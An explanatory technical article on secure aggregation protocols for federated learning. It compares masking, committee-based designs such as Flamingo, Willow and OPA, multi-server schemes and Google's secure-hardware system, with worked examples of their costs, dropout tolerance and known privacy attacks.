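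With 100 clients and up to 33 colluders, a protocol can lose at most 66 clients while removing the masks, because it needs replies from at least 34. If 33 replies were enough, the colluders could supply them all and help the server decode a sum it wasn't entitled to.

A protocol that tolerates every possible number of dropouts up to this limit needs a very large setup. In the scheme by Zhu and colleagues, each client sends every other client key material as long as the model. With a million 16-bit weights, that is about 285 megabytes per client, compared with 6 megabytes when the group plans for at most 20 dropouts. They prove that no protocol with the same tolerance can cut the total by half. The clients also need new masks for every sum, so phones would have to send this much data again each round. Seeds are therefore the only practical choice for phones, even though they rely on a computational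 assumption.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the clients must help remove the masks even if nobody drops out. Otherwise, a single late upload could give the server two sums that it could subtract from each other, which is also the danger when clients retry a failed decryption.

Their scheme does shorten the final replies. In this example, earlier schemes that prepare for the maximum number of dropouts require replies totalling 34 model lengths, however many clients are missing. In the new scheme, clients send their replies in instalments until the server has enough. If everyone is present, the total is about 1.5 model lengths, or 43 kilobytes per client. It reaches 34 only if the maximum of 66 clients are missing.

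### Waiting for the other clients

The 2017 protocol takes four rounds of messages with an honest-but-curious server: the clients publish keys, exchange shares, upload their masked updates and help remove the masks. With a dishonest server, it adds a fifth round to check signatures before the masks are removed. In each round, the server has to wait for enough clients before anyone can continue. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) points out that this waiting can make a protocol slow even if its computations are fast. In a 2017 test between distant data centres with 500 clients, each client took about 13 seconds on average, of which less than one was computation. One-shot protocols, in which a client sends one message and leaves, avoid the wait by giving the remaining work to a committee.

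Clients can't save time by reusing masks. If a client adds the same total mask to two updates, the server can subtract one upload from the other and learn exactly how the update changed. Earlier protocols, including the one by Bell and colleagues, therefore repeat the setup for every training round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) lets clients go through many rounds after one setup.

Clients can also keep the same encryption keys for many rounds. Capano and colleagues describe recent protocols based on a threshold version of Joye–Libert, an additive encryption scheme in which each client has its own key. In each round, at least t online clients help the server construct a key that works only for that round's sum. These protocols don't need a second mask, but Mansouri and colleagues note that additive encryption makes uploads longer and requires significant computation on each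 client.

### Only sums, and the server sees them

Masks cancel when the server adds the uploads, but not when it multiplies them, so masking can't be used for training on encrypted data. It reveals too much even in some simple calculations. In one training method, for example, each client votes to raise or lower a weight, and the server follows the majority. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) explains that ordinary masking gives the server the exact tally. If three clients vote +1 or −1 and the sum is 3, the server knows they all voted +1. From the majority result alone, it couldn't tell whether one had disagreed.

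The server also learns the sum in every round, and therefore the new model. With a collective key, the clients can instead decrypt the sum for themselves or an outside recipient without revealing it to the server. This matters to a group of hospitals that wants to keep its model private, but less to a company training a model for its own use.

A dishonest server can also use the sum to attack a client. Mansouri and colleagues describe a server that sends most clients a doctored model that makes their updates zero, and sends one client a different model. The sum is then that client's update. The shares and the threshold don't prevent this, because the masks still work as intended. Encryption doesn't prevent it either if the server receives the decrypted sum. Clients can protect themselves by checking that they all received the same model.

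Differential privacy limits what the sum reveals, but dropouts weaken it if each client adds only part of the random noise. If 100 clients each add a hundredth of the required variance and 20 drop out, the noise in the sum has only 80% of the required variance. To tolerate up to 20 dropouts, each client must add an eightieth instead. If everyone stays, the noise variance is 25% higher than necessary, which makes the model slightly less accurate.

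## Can a committee or secure hardware decrypt on the users' behalf?

A phone in the 2017 masking protocol has to stay connected for four rounds of messages, and in each round the server waits for slow phones. In an example by Bell-Clark and colleagues, suitable phones appear at 10 per second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have left before the last arrive. Several newer designs therefore let a client send one message and leave. A small committee of phones, a few independent servers, or a program running in secure hardware then decrypts the sum.

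### Flamingo: encrypted seeds for a committee

Flamingo, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the pairwise masks and self-masks of earlier protocols but changes who helps remove them. Public randomness determines which clients form a committee of decryptors. The decryptors create a public key together and hold shares of its secret key. Each client encrypts the seeds of its pairwise masks under this public key. It also splits the seed of its self-mask into shares and encrypts one for each decryptor. It uploads all this with its masked update and can then disconnect.

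In the earlier masking example, clients 1 and 2 shared the seeds 6 and 18 with client 3. If client 3 never uploads, the committee decrypts those seeds from the messages of clients 1 and 2, and the server uses them to remove the leftover masks. For clients 1 and 2, the committee releases only the self-mask seeds. Before decrypting anything, the committee members sign and exchange lists of who uploaded, so that the server can't give them conflicting lists and collect both kinds of seed for the same client.

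Clients don't need a new setup for each round, because each pair keeps one long-term secret and combines it with the round number to get a fresh seed. Clients can also mix a fingerprint of the model they received into the seed. If the server sends one client a different model to isolate its update, that client's masks no longer cancel and the sum is unreadable.

In a test with 1,000 clients and updates of 16,000 values, an ordinary client needed 0.22 seconds of computation. A decryptor needed about two-thirds of a second more and exchanged extra data slightly larger than one update, an amount that doesn't grow with the model. Computing ten sums took a third as long as with the sparse masking protocol of 2020, mainly because the server waited for all the clients only once per round. The clients and the network were simulated, and at most 1% of clients dropped out at each step.

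Flamingo fixes the full set of clients before training starts and needs a directory of their public keys. The committee also has to recover seeds one by one. With 1,000 clients, 40 neighbours per client and ten dropouts, it recovers 990 self-mask seeds and about 400 pairwise seeds.

#### What a committee can refuse to reveal

A sum can expose one person's data if only that person contributed to part of it. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) extends Flamingo so that the committee unmasks an entry only if enough clients have a non-zero value there. The decryptors can't send seeds, because a seed would unmask every entry, so they send the masks themselves. This makes their messages much longer, although the team does it only for the most exposed layers, which make up between 5% and 40% of the update.

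Each client tells the server which of its entries are non-zero so that the committee can count contributors. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk, but in the earlier word-tally example, the non-zero entries reveal which words the user typed.

### Willow: one short key for the whole model

Willow uses homomorphic encryption so that the committee does not have to handle seeds one by one. Each client encrypts its update with its own short key, using a scheme in which adding the ciphertexts also adds the keys. The committee then reveals only the sum of the keys.

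Suppose three clients again want the sum of 1, 2 and 3. The modulus is 10,007 and everyone knows the random number 4,319. A client with the message m picks a small key k and a small noise e, and sends

4,319·k + 10·e + m

| Client | Key | Noise | Message | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8,649 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5,670 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2,983 |

The server adds the numbers and gets 7,295. The committee tells it that the keys add up to 4, so it subtracts 4 × 4,319, which is 7,269 modulo 10,007. That leaves 26. The noise is always a multiple of 10, so the remainder after dividing 26 by 10 is the sum of the messages, 6.

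To encrypt a second weight, each client uses the same key with another public number in place of 4,319. The committee's answer of 4 is enough to decrypt that sum too, and would be enough for a million more. In the real scheme, a key is a polynomial with 2,048 to 16,384 coefficients, however many weights the model has.

The committee learns the sum of the clients' keys through collective encryption, which earlier sections applied to whole updates. The committee members hold the collective key, and clients encrypt only their short keys under it. If a member drops out before sending its decryption share, the others rebuild that member's secret, which is then exposed. A committee that computes many sums would therefore need new keys from time to time.

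This spares the key holders most of the traffic. Helping to decrypt a million weights under a collective key took 31 MB of communication per client, whereas Bell-Clark and colleagues put a Willow decryptor's communication at 124 KB for updates of up to ten million values. The decryptor computes its decryption share in a fraction of a second and takes up to 1.7 seconds during setup to prove that it is following the protocol.

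Each client's upload also shrinks, because the encrypted update no longer has to leave room for smudging noise. With 1,000 clients and ten million 16-bit values, the encrypted update takes up 33.5 MB, or 27 bits per value, and the encrypted key adds a quarter of a megabyte. Masking needs 26 bits per value for a group of about that size.

#### Why each client must prove that it knows its key

The server learns the sum of the keys, and a dishonest client can exploit this. If client 2 colludes with the server, it can copy client 1's encrypted key, reverse the sign and submit the result as its own key. The keys then add up to 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, which is client 3's key, so the server can read client 3's update.

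Willow therefore requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key it encrypted. The client takes up to 1.8 seconds to produce the proof, and the server takes up to 407 milliseconds to check it, while Flamingo's server spends about 2.5 milliseconds per client in total. But the checks can run in parallel, and at 2024 cloud prices a sum over a million clients would cost less than 50 cents.

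In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in Willow's security proof. The attack is ruled out only if the zero-knowledge proofs have a stronger property called simulation extractability, which means that seeing other clients' proofs does not help anyone forge a new one.

A dishonest server could also ask the committee to decrypt a single client's key instead of the sum. In the version of Willow that guards against this, a group of verifiers checks that the server added many keys and counted each client at most once. The verifiers check about 1.5 kilobytes of data per client, or 12 gigabytes for eight million clients. Hafezi and colleagues replace this data with one proof of less than 60 kilobytes, which takes under a second to verify.

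Willow lets anyone contribute without a registered identity, so the verifiers can't tell whether the clients are real people. A server could surround one phone with thousands of invented clients, then subtract their known updates from the total to find the phone's. The TACITA paper, posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), says in its abstract that Willow therefore achieves differential privacy at best. TACITA, a competing protocol, uses a directory of clients' public keys instead, so its clients can't be as anonymous.

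### A committee whose members speak only once

LightSecAgg, described earlier, recovers only the total of the clients' masks, but its clients have to share whole masks because the sum of ordinary seeds doesn't generate the sum of their masks. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) removes this obstacle with a seed-homomorphic generator, which expands the sum of two seeds into the sum of their masks, sometimes with a small error that rounding removes.

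Each client masks its update with a fresh seed and splits the seed among the committee members with Shamir's method. Suppose three clients have the seeds 2, 4 and 3, and any two of three members must be able to recover the total. Modulo 11, the clients might use these shares:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (seed 2) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Client 2 (seed 4) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
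| Client 3 (seed 3) | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Each member sends the server only its total. If member 3 is offline, the server computes the sum of the seeds as 2 × 7 − 5 = 9 and expands it into the sum of the masks. If a client never uploads, the members leave its shares out of their totals.

Willow's committee needs a setup before the clients upload, and two rounds of messages to decrypt. *OPA* needs no setup, and each client and committee member sends only one message per sum. A phone could therefore serve on the committee without having been online earlier in the round. However, every client must prepare a share for every member, and the members' total work grows with the number of clients.

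Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured less than a second of server computation, even as the number of clients grew. Mehmood and colleagues, who propose a competing protocol, say that OPA requires substantial computation from both the server and the clients. Flower AI's *Secure aggregation, one shot* describes software that Karthikeyan's team at JPMorgan contributed to Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, along with a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The software uses the same components, seed-homomorphic generators and threshold secret sharing. The team tested it with ten clients on a credit card fraud dataset, where it ran faster than the best protocol of 2019. This test shows that the software works, but not how it would perform with thousands of phones.

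### What are the odds of a bad committee?

Most of Flamingo's tests use a committee of 60. If all 60 members complete the setup, the protocol works as intended while fewer than a third of them, or 20, are missing or corrupt. Twenty corrupt members could decrypt seeds by themselves, and if 20 are absent or refuse to cooperate, the round may fail.

Suppose each member has a 10% chance of being offline and a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. On average, nine of the 60 are missing or corrupt. The number reaches 20 in about one round out of 3,200, or roughly once in the 3,000 rounds that Google used for its keyboard model. The chance of 20 corrupt members is about six in a trillion. Both risks rise steeply if more of the population is corrupt:

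| Corrupt clients in the population | Chance that 20 or more members are missing or corrupt | Chance that 20 or more are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03% | 6 in a trillion |
| 10% | 1.1% | 8 in ten million |
| 20% | 33% | 1.1% |

Dropouts also cluster in time. If 18% of members are offline during the day, the first chance rises from 0.03% to 4.4%, even if only 5% are corrupt.

These odds depend on a fair draw, so Flamingo uses public randomness to choose the committee. A server that chose the members itself could fill the committee with phones it controls. The odds also assume that the attacker chooses which phones to corrupt before the draw. Corrupting 5% of a million phones means corrupting 50,000, but an attacker who learned the members' identities would need to corrupt only 20. The security proof excludes this attack by assuming that the set of corrupt clients never changes. Flamingo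 can periodically transfer the key to a new committee with refreshed shares, but it does this to spread the work fairly, not to stop such an attacker.

### Several servers instead of a committee

Organisations with reliable machines can take the committee's place. In the simplest design, a client splits its update between two servers. To send the number 3 modulo 100, it might give 58 to one server and 45 to the other. Each server adds up what it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the clients' updates. A client can leave as soon as it has sent both parts, and its update stays private unless the servers pool their data.

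Each client has to send both servers data as long as its update, so the second organisation needs about as much capacity as the first. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a partner with both the resources and the independence. In Willow, a second server could act as the whole committee and would handle only keys.

In Mario, a system by Nguyen and colleagues, several servers hold a threshold key. The decryption shares are as long as the model, but servers can handle that load more easily than phones. Any number of clients can drop out. If fewer than half the servers are malicious, the others can still produce the correct sum, whereas Flamingo and Willow may stop without a result. Mario ran 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, a two-server protocol.

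Users have no technical way to check that the servers don't collude. They have to rely on the organisations' contracts, reputations and conflicting interests.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program's memory hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running there, which is called remote attestation. A client can therefore encrypt its data for a particular program instead of a person or an organisation. Meta's Papaya system used such hardware to add up updates from phones.

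*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) gives Google's reasons for moving toward secure hardware. Protocols that reveal only sums can't use some of the best methods for adding differential privacy, so the models they train are less accurate. These protocols are also vulnerable to a server that invents clients to isolate one person's data.

#### What Google uses now

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now trains models for Gboard. Google's previous system computed updates on phones and protected them with techniques such as masking and, later, Willow. In the new system, phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and secure hardware does all the training.

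Before uploading, a phone obtains a public key from a key service that runs in secure hardware. It checks that a public log lists both the service's software and a policy naming the programs that may process the data. The phone then encrypts its data, ties it to that policy, uploads it and disconnects. The key service gives the decryption key only to hardware running an approved program. Those programs must add differential privacy to the results before releasing them. The service is also designed to make the data impossible to decrypt after a set time, such as 30 days.

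This solves the dropout problem about as completely as training on ciphertexts would, and the arithmetic runs at nearly ordinary speed. For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

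Having all the data also improves privacy. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system might use one phone's data eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system used it at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, so it could meet the same privacy limit with little more than half the noise.

Google then tested a model from the new system against the one in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and correction rate were about the same in both. The new model's privacy budget, which measures how much a model can reveal about any one device, was a third as large. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has ten million weights, and larger ones may need secure graphics processors.

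A crash during training creates the same danger as a client that resends a decryption share with new noise. If the program repeated a round whose result it had already released, the operator would see two noisy versions of that result. The key service therefore lets a restarted program resume only from a state saved at or after the last release. For example, a program that releases a model in round 200 and fails in round 206 can resume from the state it saved after any round from 200 to 205.

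#### What the hardware must be trusted for

Users have to trust AMD and Intel, whose chips isolate the programs and sign the statements about them. They also have to trust the software on their own phones to check the log. And somebody has to read the published programs to confirm that the results are anonymous, because the log shows what a program does but doesn't prevent Google from approving a bad one. A failure would be worse than in the old system because it could expose the training data itself, not just an update.

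The isolation is imperfect. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google employees, shows how an insider could get around the privacy protection on Google's platform. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier use of that platform, for statistics about devices.

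In one attack, several machines count which apps people use on which kind of phone, and the insider supplies every contribution except the victim's. The encrypted message between machines is 190 bytes long if the victim adds Reddit on Android, which is already in the list, and 217 bytes if the victim adds Reddit on iOS, which needs a new row. The insider can tell which entry the victim added by watching the network, without decrypting anything.

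In another attack, the insider watches how much memory the program uses. A table takes more memory once it outgrows its allotted space, so the insider fills it almost to that point and sees whether the victim's entry makes it grow.

Google has fixed the first leak by adding a random amount of padding to each message, and proposes fixing the second by enlarging tables at random moments. Other leaks remain open problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. An attacker who controls the machine hosting an AMD environment can also see when the encrypted contents of a memory location change, because the chip encrypts the same data at the same location the same way each time.

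The two demonstrated attacks concern counting, and the team didn't try them on model training. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. A flaw in a chip would affect every user whose data it could decrypt, whereas an attack on a committee has to compromise many separate phones.

### Who must be online, and who must be trusted?

| Design | What a client sends | Who must be online afterwards | What privacy depends on |
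|---|---|---|---|
| Collective key, t-of-n | An encrypted update and, if it helps to decrypt, a share as long as the model | At least t clients | Fewer than t clients collude with the server |
| Masking (2017) | A masked update and short secret shares | Enough clients to recover the seeds | Too few clients collude to recover them alone |
| Flamingo | A masked update and encrypted seeds | About two-thirds of the committee | Less than a third of the committee is corrupt |
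| Willow | An encrypted update, an encrypted short key and a proof | More than half the committee | Most of the committee is honest, as are most verifiers if the server may cheat |
| OPA | A masked update and shares of a seed | Enough of the committee to meet its threshold | Too few members collude to meet it |
| Two servers with split updates | Half of a split update to each server | Both servers | The servers don't collude |
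| Mario | An encrypted update | At least t servers | Fewer than t servers collude |
| Google's secure hardware | Encrypted training data | The key service and the training machines | The chips keep data hidden, and the approved programs are sound |

These designs can also be combined. Willow's verifiers handle no secrets, so Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest running their checks in secure hardware. The committee's encryption would still keep the data secret, so the hardware would have to be trusted only to run the right program, and a side channel in it would reveal nothing about anyone's update.
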